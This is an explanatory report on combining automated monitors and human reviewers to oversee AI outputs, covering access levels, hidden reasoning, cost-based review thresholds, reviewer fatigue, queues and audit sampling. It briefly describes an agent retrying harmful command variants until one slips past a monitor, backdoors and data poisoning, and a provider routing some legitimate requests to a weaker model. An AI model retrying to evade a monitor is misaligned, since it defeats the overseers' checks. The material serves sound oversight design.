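# Combining automated and human review to monitor AI systems that cannot be fully inspected

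## Why outputs are monitored and how the work is divided

Output monitoring means examining what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces to catch harmful or mistaken results. The outputs may be chatbot replies, commands that coding programs propose, AI-generated images or the findings of software that reads X-rays. Many organisations divide the work between software and people, because few can pay people to read everything and few trust software to settle everything. The software, called a monitor, gives each output a score or a label and settles the clear cases. Human reviewers decide the rest. The monitor may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier (a program that has learned from examples to sort items into categories) or another language model. Passing a case from the monitor to a reviewer, or from one reviewer to a more senior one, is called escalation. Wang and Rachev (2026),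 in *Operating Imperfect AI*, describe this division of labour in fraud detection, content moderation and radiology.

### Four obstacles to inspection

An engineer who could inspect a system's workings directly might not need to wait for a fault to appear in its outputs. Four obstacles can prevent direct inspection, and a single system can have all of them.

One reason AI systems cannot be fully inspected is that many companies keep their models' weights secret. Weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and a model's behaviour depends on them. In these cases, the provider, which makes the system, holds the weights, while the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, sends requests and receives answers. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making companies less open about their data and designs, though the makers of Llama 4, Qwen and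 DeepSeek publish some of these details. Companies also restrict access for security. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that deeper access makes it easier to steal weights or reconstruct a model's design.

Providers may also hide the reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer, and someone who read it might notice a bad plan early. OpenAI tells developers that these "reasoning tokens are not visible via the API", the interface other companies' software uses to access its models, although customers pay for them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The customer gets either an empty field or a summary written by a different model. A deployer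 that monitors such summaries therefore relies on one model's account of another's reasoning. However, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers that returned the raw text in March 2026.

People can have access to all of a model's weights without understanding how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what researchers know about how they do it. Designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can examine every weight and still not know why the model gave one scan a high score.

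The remaining obstacle is volume, which would persist even if researchers fully understood the system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a program that carries out programming tasks in many steps. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that once its sessions last for hours or run in parallel, a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck. In the simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the share of posts that people can read is roughly the number of moderators times their hourly pace times their hours, divided by the number of posts. For example, if 100 moderators each read 60 posts an hour for seven hours (invented figures), they get through 42,000 posts, which is 0.42% of a daily flow of ten million.

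### What each kind of access allows

Black-box access lets someone see a system's inputs and outputs but not its weights or internal computation. Somewhat deeper access adds output probabilities. A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each candidate before it picks the next one. These probabilities give some idea of how close the choice was. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities also let an evaluator estimate a model's performance directly, while an evaluator who sees only outputs must draw many samples. Still deeper access includes the model's internals, meaning its weights and its activations, the values that arise inside the model as it processes an input. Charnock and colleagues expect this to permit the most accurate evaluations.

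The middle category is often called "grey-box", but the term's meaning varies. Charnock and colleagues class output probabilities as grey-box and the raw chain of thought as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes both as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for a deployer's logs, prompts and records of tool use. A contract that promises grey-box access should therefore list what that access includes.

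In practice the probabilities are hard to get. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that, among the providers of leading closed models, OpenAI had withdrawn the probabilities from its reasoning services, Google had switched them off for Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic had never offered them. Thirteen of the paper's methods needed probabilities or internal states, and none of them could run on those models. The remaining option is to estimate uncertainty from the answers themselves, as Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) do in *Pinocchio*.

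Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical incident to show how access affects an investigation. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider has the weights and training data, so it can test whether someone poisoned that data. The firm can compare logs and prompts and replay parts of the episode, but it cannot examine the model. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and must infer the cause from them, with much less confidence.

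*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it works for any type of model and gives evidence of how the system behaves. Charnock and colleagues object that sampling cannot cover the range of possible inputs and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Their objection applies more strongly to tests before release than to monitoring in use, because live monitoring does not require guessing which inputs will arrive. However, a monitor can react to a backdoor only after somebody has triggered it.

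### The path of one output

Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot drafts a reply to a customer who has asked about doubling a dose. Fixed rules check the draft first. They might include a blocklist of forbidden phrases or, for images, hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists both methods alongside classifiers and reasoning models. Fixed rules are predictable and need little computing power, but they catch only what someone specified in advance.

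The draft passes the rules, and the monitor gives it a score of 0.45 on a scale from 0 (surely harmless) to 1 (surely harmful). The pharmacy has set two thresholds, at 0.20 and 0.90. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes the general scheme, in which software decides cases below the lower threshold and above the upper one, and people decide those in between, in the review band. The software would have sent the draft to the customer without human review at 0.05 and blocked it at 0.95. At 0.45, the draft goes to a pharmacist, who approves it, blocks it or escalates it to a senior colleague. Moving either threshold changes both the errors and the pharmacists' workload.

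A customer who gets no answer may appeal, and a second person then reviews the case. Appeals mostly correct wrongful blocking, since a customer who receives a dangerous reply may not realize anything is wrong. So the pharmacy also needs an audit sample, in which people check randomly chosen cases, including automatically approved ones, to estimate error rates.

Real systems often leave out some of these steps. Microsoft's default filter for its Azure OpenAI service has a severity threshold for each type of harm and no review band. If a prompt or an answer exceeds the threshold, the filter blocks the request and returns an error that names the type of harm.

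### Checking before and checking afterwards

Microsoft's filter acts before an output takes effect, and its abuse monitoring works later. Authorised employees may read flagged material and confirm or correct the software's classification, unless the customer has approval for modified monitoring without human review. OpenAI also has trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. The possible outcomes OpenAI lists for ChatGPT users include a warning, a blocked response, a bar on sharing the chat and, in rare cases, a ban.

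An earlier check can prevent harm, but it delays every output, even harmless ones, so fast software is better suited to it than people are. A later check can take hours and use more context, but the harm may already have happened. It can also find patterns that aren't visible in any single output. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring all traffic on models of that class to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that work across many requests and partly to find harmless requests that its safeguards had caught.

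Whether an output can be undone is a fair guide to whether it should be checked before or after it takes effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits to files inside the user's project skip the monitor because version control keeps earlier states of the files, so the user can review the edits later. Deleting a shared database calls for a check beforehand. Later checks also depend on good records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to preserve transcripts, timestamps and the model version, since a provider can change a model without notice and the same prompt may then give a different answer.

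### Two alternatives to asking a person

A monitor can return a doubtful output to the AI with a reason for the refusal, instead of holding it for a reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode does this when its monitor blocks a command, and also instructs the AI to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user, or shuts down if no user is present. Cursor, another coding tool, also sends the explanation to the agent, so that its monitor doesn't create more approval requests. For chatbots, the system in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) rewrites filtered answers. In an audit of 109 examples, 37 rewrites kept some useful substance and 72 were refusals tailored to the context.

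After a false alarm, the agent can try again without taking up anyone's time. But each attempt is also another chance for the monitor to err. If a monitor missed one harmful command in ten, and its errors were independent, an agent that tried three harmful variants would get at least one through about 27% of the time. The design therefore needs a limit on refusals.

The other alternative is to pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor), and Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answers them. Users are told about the switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and accepted that some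 legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8.

This makes a cautious monitor less disruptive, because a researcher with an innocent question still gets a good answer, whereas a plain filter would block it. The approach works only if the weaker model is safe to use on the topic. Anthropic said switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes both harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms.

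### Counting errors, including the invisible ones

The table below defines the main measures and applies the first four to an example with 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor in the example has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all outputs that are harmful | 100 of 100,000, or 0.1% |
| Catch rate (technically, recall) | Share of harmful outputs that the monitor stops | 90 of 100, or 90% |
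| Miss | A harmful output that gets through | 10 outputs |
| False alarm | A harmless output that the monitor flags or blocks | 999 outputs, 1% of 99,900 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated and actual probabilities | About 10% of cases scored 0.10 prove harmful |

The monitor flags 1,089 outputs, and only 90 of them, about 8%, are harmful. The share is this low, even though the monitor is working properly, because 1% of the many harmless outputs is far more than 90% of the few harmful ones. If 10,000 of the 100,000 outputs were harmful, the same monitor would raise 9,000 true alarms and 900 false ones, and about 91% of its flags would be right. A deployer therefore needs to know its own base rate, as well as the vendor's catch rate and false-alarm rate, to estimate reviewers' workload.

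Suppose reviewers read all 1,089 flagged cases and judge each one correctly. They learn that 90 were harmful, but not whether the other 98,911 outputs contain 10 harmful ones or 910. The flagged cases would be the same either way, even though the catch rate would be only 9% if there were 910. Reviewers can distinguish the two situations only by checking unflagged outputs, and they need a random sample to estimate the rate. The sample also has to be large enough, because if only 10 of the 98,911 outputs were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

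Calibrated scores seem to offer a way round this, as long as the calibration is accurate. Muric and Minton add up the scores of the automatically approved cases to get the expected number of misses. For example, 50,000 outputs that each score 0.0002 should include 10 harmful ones. Wang and Rachev point out that conditions drift, so that the same score comes to mean a higher risk, and an organisation needs to check some low-scoring cases to notice the change.

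Automated review can also miss things that no threshold adjustment would catch. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 posts that automatic labelling on the social network Bluesky had missed. For 14 of them, no category that Bluesky's rules used scored near its threshold, but the same commercial classifier gave scores of 0.80 or more in categories that the rules ignored. Anthropic tested auto mode for misses on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards. This is a sensible start, but the set could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

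Reviewers also make errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Muric and Minton leave this bias out of their calculation by assuming perfect reviewers, but a reviewer who agrees with every flag adds cost without improving accuracy. The studies that Wang and Rachev cite suggest that people can rely too much or too little on algorithmic advice, and that showing them the AI's confidence score sometimes biases their decisions. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests, can have a similar effect. In an audit sample, it is safer to hide the monitor's score and mix flagged cases with unflagged ones, because otherwise the audit partly measures how readily reviewers agree with the monitor.

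## Where to draw the line and how many reviewers it takes

An online pharmacy might send chatbot replies scored between 0.20 and 0.90 to a pharmacist for review. Each threshold should be the score at which one way of handling a case starts to cost less than another, so a deployer can calculate both thresholds from the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review. The number of cases that fall between them then determines how many reviewers the deployer needs.

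### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow showed when a classifier should decline to decide. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give the modern form of the rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. A wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, a right one carries none, and declining carries a fixed penalty c. If the classifier's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving it has an expected penalty of 0.3, so declining is better when c is 0.2. In general, the classifier should decline whenever its best answer's probability of being right is 1 − c or less.

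With two possible answers, harmful and harmless, the rule has the classifier decline when the probability of harm is between c and 1 − c. For c = 0.2, that is between 0.2 and 0.8. The value of c has to be below 0.5 because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time, so with a higher c, declining would never be better than answering.

Chow also worked out how errors fall as more cases are declined. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve plotting errors against declined cases equals the threshold c, because a case at the edge of the band has an error probability of exactly c. Widening the band by 100 cases prevents about 20 errors when c is 0.2, but only about two when c is 0.02. Since c falls as the band widens, each further reduction in errors takes more reviews.

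The rule has two gaps when used for monitoring. It weights both kinds of error equally, though a dangerous reply about a dose is usually much worse than a needless refusal. It also assigns a fixed penalty to declining a case, when in practice a person then decides the case and may get it wrong.

### Two thresholds from four costs and error rates

Let p be the probability that a reply is harmful. Sending a harmful reply costs the pharmacy M on average, blocking a harmless one costs B, and a review costs R. The reviewer stops a share s of the harmful replies (the catch rate) and wrongly blocks a share f of the harmless ones. The three ways of treating a reply then have these expected costs:

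| Treatment | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pass | pM |
| Block | (1 − p)B |
| Review | R + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fB |

The pharmacy pays R for every review. It also loses M when a harmful reply gets past the reviewer, and B when the reviewer blocks a harmless one.

At the lower threshold, passing and reviewing cost the same. Setting pM equal to the cost of review and subtracting p(1 − s)M from both sides leaves psM = R + (1 − p)fB. Solving for p gives:

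lower threshold = (R + fB) / (sM + fB)

At the upper threshold, blocking and reviewing cost the same, and the same steps give:

upper threshold = ((1 − f)B − R) / ((1 − s)M + (1 − f)B)

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses the same pair of fractions in medicine to decide when a doctor should do nothing, test, or treat without testing. The diagnostic test takes the place of the reviewer, and R is the test's cost and harm.

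Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful reply costs the pharmacy $100 on average (most do no damage and a few do a lot), a wrongly blocked reply costs $2 in lost business, and a review costs $1. With a perfect reviewer, s is 1 and f is 0, and the thresholds reduce to R/M = 0.01 and 1 − R/B = 0.50. A reply with a 2% chance of harm goes to the pharmacist, because sending it has an expected cost of $2 and a review costs $1. The software blocks a reply with a 60% chance of harm, because blocking has an expected cost of 80 cents, which is less than the cost of a review.

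So the band need not centre on 0.5. This band's upper end is 0.5, and most of the replies inside it are probably harmless. The pharmacy's original thresholds of 0.20 and 0.90 would be right for a perfect reviewer costing $1 per reply only if a harmful reply cost $5 and a wrongly blocked one cost $10. A manager who saw those costs would probably change the thresholds.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

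The band depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. The table keeps the same three costs and changes only the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Catch rate s | False-alarm rate f | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Most a review can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.500 | $1.96 |
| Good | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.041 | $1.47 |
| Poor | 0.136 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.011 | $0.27 |

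The good reviewer's upper threshold is less than a tenth of the perfect reviewer's. If a reply has a 40% chance of harm, a reviewer who misses one harmful reply in five leaves an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.2 × $100 = $8, while blocking the reply costs $1.20. Training that raised the catch rate from 0.80 to 0.95 would lift the upper threshold from 0.041 to 0.13.

For the poor reviewer, the lower threshold is above the upper one, so no band exists. At every value of p, either passing or blocking has a lower expected loss than review. The catch rate of 13.6% comes from an experiment on approving coding agents' actions, and the zero false-alarm rate is a generous assumption.

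The last column gives a quick test of whether review is worth having at all. Without reviewers, the pharmacy would use a single threshold at B/(M + B), or about 0.0196, where passing and blocking each cost $1.96. A reviewer is most useful at that point and removes a share s − f of the cost. Review is therefore worth paying for only if

R < (s − f) × MB/(M + B)

If each review costs $1, s − f has to exceed about 0.51. The poor reviewer would have to charge less than 27 cents per review, which pays for about 48 seconds of work at $20 an hour.

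The formula for the upper threshold treats B as constant, but a pharmacy that blocked every reply with more than a 4% chance of harm would turn away many customers with innocent questions. Some would stop using the service, which would raise the average cost of a blocked reply. A deployer that gets a very low upper threshold should recalculate it with a higher B before using it.

### Calculated and intuitive thresholds

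Research on tuberculosis treatment gives a reason to doubt thresholds set by asking experienced staff at what score they would start to worry. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews estimates of the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. For cases that a smear test had not confirmed, the calculated threshold was around 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%, while the calculated ones ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%.

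One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. Moderators may feel the same about blocking. But de Rooij and colleagues also suggest that calculations can leave out pressures that clinicians consider, such as scarce resources. A large gap between the two numbers is a good reason to recheck M and B, but the gap alone doesn't show which number is wrong.

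The same review shows how far a band can move with the stakes. In a South African study of hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, the results implied testing stable patients when the probability of disease was between 8.2% and 97%, and unstable patients when it was between 0.08% and 23%. These ranges leave out the cost of the test, which would narrow them. A deployer whose chatbot answers questions about both opening hours and overdoses has the same reason to use more than one band.

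### How accurate the probability has to be

All of this assumes that p is right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The probabilities don't have to be fully calibrated, though, because a classifier only has to establish which side of a threshold a case is on, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out. With c = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

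This is still demanding for the pharmacy, because a lower threshold of 0.01 requires a monitor that can separate replies with a 1 in 200 chance of harm from those with a 1 in 50 chance. Getting usable probabilities out of a language model is a separate problem.

People also have to agree on what counts as harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Because the reviewers were simulated, this is weak evidence of how much human reviewers disagree, but a monitor trained on the pragmatic reviewer's labels would produce a different p from one trained on the cautious reviewer's.

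### A fixed number of reviews

Most organisations can't hire a reviewer as soon as a calculation shows that one would be worthwhile. Muric and Minton therefore start from a maximum number of reviews and look for the two thresholds that do best within that limit. If both kinds of error matter equally and reviewers are perfect, reviewing a case prevents p or 1 − p errors on average, whichever is smaller, so the cases with p nearest 0.5 should be reviewed first.

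With unequal costs, the best cases to review lie around B/(M + B) instead. A deployer can find them by raising R in the formulas until its staff can read every case in the band. At $1.50 a review, the perfect reviewer's band shrinks from 0.01–0.50 to 0.015–0.25. Most of the reduction is at the top of the band, where blocking is a cheap alternative to review.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. They measured performance with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. When 20% of the cases were reviewed, the best F1 was about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. The share of positive decisions that were correct rose quickly with the first reviews and then levelled off, while the share of actual positives caught rose more gradually.

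They also tried the method on their own software for deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. F1 passed 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. However, they had no correct answers to compare with, so they computed F1 from the software's own scores, assuming these were calibrated. The result therefore measures the software's confidence.

The assumption of perfect reviewers matters even more, because fallible reviewers can add more errors than they remove. Suppose the good reviewer from the table reads 1,000 cases that each have a 3% chance of harm, and that missed harms and false alarms count equally. The monitor would have passed all 1,000 and made 30 errors. The reviewer removes 24 of these but adds about 48 false alarms. With errors weighted equally, even free review helps only when p is between about 0.06 and 0.83, so widening the band beyond that range to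 use up the budget would increase the number of errors.

### Comparing the person with the machine

The formulas assume the reviewer has the same catch rate for all cases, but people are better at some cases than others. Learning-to-defer methods account for this. The basic rule, stated in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), is to pass a case to the person when the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right about it.

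Suppose a monitor is 70% sure about a reply in Portuguese, and the reviewer on duty reads Portuguese poorly and would be right 60% of the time. A band based on uncertainty would escalate the reply, while learning to defer would leave it with the monitor. If the monitor is 95% sure about a reply on a drug interaction and a pharmacist would be right 99% of the time, learning to defer would send the reply to the pharmacist. The software needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer to learn these differences. The basic version also treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the person's time, so a deployer would still have to add M, B and R.

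A person's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so their false-alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. If the pharmacy's reviewers had a catch rate of 0.8 and their false-alarm rate rose by the same amount, their band would shrink from 0.017–0.030 to 0.019–0.020, and almost no cases would be worth sending them by late morning.

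Mou and colleagues respond by having the software consider the reviewer's recent record and decide more cases itself when that record worsens. Their method beat ordinary learning to defer on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech. All the reviewers were simulated, although in the image test the changes in their accuracy followed those of real annotators. In live use the record would have gaps, because it could include only cases that the reviewer decided and somebody later verified.

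In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulate a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as cases accumulate. Since each case escalated after the warm-up makes the reviewer a little less accurate on later ones, the software learns to plan over a whole session and may decide a hard case itself near the end. This method was more accurate than earlier ones for the same amount of human work.

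Fatigue can make more review less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, escalating all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of the actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was escalated.

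This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break or hands over to a colleague. The pharmacy could escalate less, shorten shifts or put a second person on duty. Comparing capacities of 25 and 50 suggests that extra capacity would help more than a better threshold.

### Which cases are worth a review

The riskiest cases are often poor candidates for review. In the pharmacy example, blocking a reply with a 95% chance of harm costs 10 cents, so even a perfect reviewer could save at most 10 cents. Reviewers can also correct some errors more easily than others, which is the other reason to consider more than risk.

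Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by multiplying the probability of an error by its severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the cost of the review. A wrong figure copied from a table is easy to correct, while an answer that claims more than a scientific finding supports is harder, because correcting it may mean rebuilding the argument.

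One test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Nearly all the reviewed answers were wrong, whether they were chosen by risk alone or by review value. However, reviewers could repair about 43 of the errors chosen by risk, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value.

The ranking also raised the share of errors that nobody reviewed, weighted by severity, from 55% to 67%. In the run that the paper breaks down by type of error, no overstated claims reached a reviewer. The researchers had also invented the wrong answers and chosen the scores for ease of correction themselves, and the gain disappeared when they raised both components of those scores by 0.2. The ranking suits a service that must publish a corrected answer. It is less useful to the pharmacy, where a reviewer can block a bad reply without correcting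 it.

Every scheme that sends uncertain cases to people can also miss cases where the monitor is confident but wrong. Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, study software that detects network intrusions. This software can confidently classify a new type of attack as ordinary traffic, and widening the band of uncertain cases a little would not send that attack to a reviewer.

Their method starts with the least certain 10% of cases and proposes replacing up to a third of them with cases whose classification looks odd beside those of the machines they connect to. Reviewers first check randomly chosen pairs, each with one case from the old queue and one proposed replacement. The software makes the remaining replacements only if the results suggest at least a 95% chance that doing so will correct more errors. This trial used about 5% of the review budget on average. Across four security tasks,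 the method corrected more errors on average than reviewing the least certain cases, even after counting the reviews used in the trial. Chatbot replies have no obvious network of neighbours, so the pharmacy would need some other sign of trouble.

One such sign is that an input looks unfamiliar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the model can't tell the classes apart, from novel ones, which differ too much from its training data. More training data may not help with ambiguity if the inputs lack the necessary information. Novel cases can come from gaps in the training data, broken sensors, deliberate deception or changes in the world. A separate filter can check for them before the classifier scores the input. If a question is unlike any the pharmacy has used to test its monitor, the pharmacy could send it straight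 to a pharmacist, whatever its score.

### From the band to the payroll

Suppose a larger service has 10,000 cases a day in its review band and each takes three minutes to review. That makes 500 hours of reviewing a day. If a reviewer can do six productive hours in a shift, the service needs 84 reviewers at work every day of the year. Someone who works 220 days a year works about 60% of days, so the service has to employ about 140 reviewers.

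At $20 per hour of reviewing, the work costs $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year before overheads. That is $1 a case, the same R as in the pharmacy example. If the service pays for eight hours to get six hours of reviewing, R rises to $1.33, and with the pharmacy's other costs the perfect reviewer's upper threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If managers, training and office space raise R to $2, it exceeds the $1.96 that even a perfect review can save, and the band disappears. A deployer that counts only wages in the formula will send too many cases to reviewers.

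### Waiting for a reviewer

Cases arrive unevenly, which an average of 500 hours does not show. If one reviewer takes three minutes a case on average, and both the arrivals and the length of reviews vary at random, the standard formula for the average wait is load / (1 − load) × 3 minutes, where load is the share of the reviewer's time in use. The table also gives the result for ten reviewers who share a queue.

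| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | about 1 second |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 5 minutes |

Raising a lone reviewer's load from 80% to 95% gets about a fifth more work done but makes each case wait almost five times as long. Sharing a queue among several reviewers shortens waits a great deal, because a case waits only when all of them are busy. Splitting the team by language or subject loses part of that benefit.

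A little slack is enough to shorten waits sharply at the service with 10,000 cases a day. If cases arrive around the clock, 500 hours of daily work requires at least 21 people reviewing at any moment. With exactly 21, they are busy 99% of the time and the average wait is about 17 minutes. With 23, it is about 45 seconds. Keeping two more reviewers on duty at all times costs about $350,000 a year at $20 an hour, roughly a tenth of the wage bill. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens while a case waits. A customer with a question about a dose won't wait 17 minutes, so the extra reviewers matter there. They matter less for checks on replies already sent, which can be done hours later.

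### When the monitor gets worse

A backlog changes the best threshold because each escalated case delays those behind it. Wang and Rachev call the cost of that delay the shadow price of capacity. In their model, software escalates a case only when the expected cost of deciding it automatically is at least the review fee plus the shadow price. As the queue grows, the shadow price rises, and the software decides more cases by itself.

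When drift makes the monitor less reliable, the threshold should instead fall so that people see more cases, as long as the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. The drawback is that reviewers are then busiest when the monitor is least reliable.

Wang and Rachev simulated a moderation service with ten cases a minute, more than its five reviewers could handle. The monitor drifted every 20 minutes on average and recovered after five minutes, and errors counted twice as much during drift.

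| Policy | Average cost | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Threshold that follows the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Threshold that follows the queue and the drift | 26.05 | 2.54% |

Adjusting the threshold to the queue brought nearly all of the savings. Adjusting it for drift as well cut the cost by only another 4% but almost halved the severe errors. The gap between the fixed threshold and the other two looks too large, though. Under the fixed threshold, the queue held only 0.22 cases on average, so the five reviewers had almost nothing to do, and a lower fixed threshold might well have done better. The simulated reviewers also never made mistakes, however long the queue.

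Changing the threshold cannot fix every overload. Wang and Rachev prove that if keeping errors within a safety limit requires more reviews, on average, than the reviewers can handle, either the queue grows without end or the organisation breaks the limit. Suppose a team can read 10,000 cases a day, and safety requires 8,000 reviews on a normal day and 20,000 on a day with drift. If one day in five has drift, the average is 10,400, so the team will fall behind even though it can keep up on most days.

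Growth in the reviewing work also leads to overload, but more slowly. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and courts, where generative AI makes submissions easier to produce. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the number in the previous month. If the reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in the work postpones it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

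Naito concludes that such institutions should limit how fast work arrives, for instance by capping submissions per person. The argument does not apply to institutions that control their own volume, such as a hospital with a fixed caseload. A public chatbot is closer to the patent office. The service with 84 reviewers a day would need 168 after 2.6 years of such growth, unless it raised its lower threshold or improved its monitor.

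### How large an audit sample has to be

An audit sample needs its own reviewer time, on top of the reviews in the band. The rule of three gives the sample's size. If people check n randomly chosen cases and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful cases is below 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need to check 30,000 cases and find none harmful.

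The rule gives the highest rate of harmful cases at which a clean sample would not be surprising. If a share q of all cases is harmful, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. A single harmful case in the sample raises the requirement from 30,000 cases to about 47,000. At three minutes each, 30,000 checks take 1,500 hours and cost $30,000, which is little for the service with the $3.65 million wage bill but a lot for a small pharmacy.

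Auditors also miss harmful cases. If they catch 80% of the ones they read, 30,000 apparently clean cases show only that the rate of harmful cases is below 1 in 8,000, and the sample has to grow to 37,500 to make up for the misses. If they catch 13.6%, the same 30,000 cases show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,360. Giving auditors more time per case may be cheaper than giving them more cases.

A deployer can spread the work out, for example by checking 300 cases a day for 100 days, which takes 15 hours a day. But the combined sample only supports a claim about the 100 days as a whole, and the monitor's accuracy can drift during that time. If the rate of harmful replies among replies the monitor passed jumped from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an audit of 300 a day would need ten days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A deployer that wants to notice such a change within a day has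 to check 3,000 cases daily, which costs about $1.1 million a year.

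## Judging when to trust a language model from its outputs

To apply its two thresholds, the pharmacy needs a probability of harm for every reply, but a language model run by another company may not supply one. If the pharmacy uses such a model as its monitor and asks whether a reply is harmful, it gets back an answer, a stated confidence if the prompt asks for one, and, from some providers, the output probabilities. The pharmacy has to use these to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. If the monitor answers "harmless" and has a 3% chance of being wrong, the reply has a 3% chance of being harmful, which the pharmacy can compare with its thresholds.

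### Stated confidence and output probabilities

Stated confidence is a number the model writes as text, such as "90%". *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) relies on it because any model with a text interface can provide it. Many leading closed models, by contrast, do not return output probabilities.

Neither number necessarily matches the model's chance of being right. Training a model to follow instructions can worsen its calibration, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), because the reward models that grade its answers tend to give higher scores for high confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that one of the two numbers can be well calibrated while the other is not.

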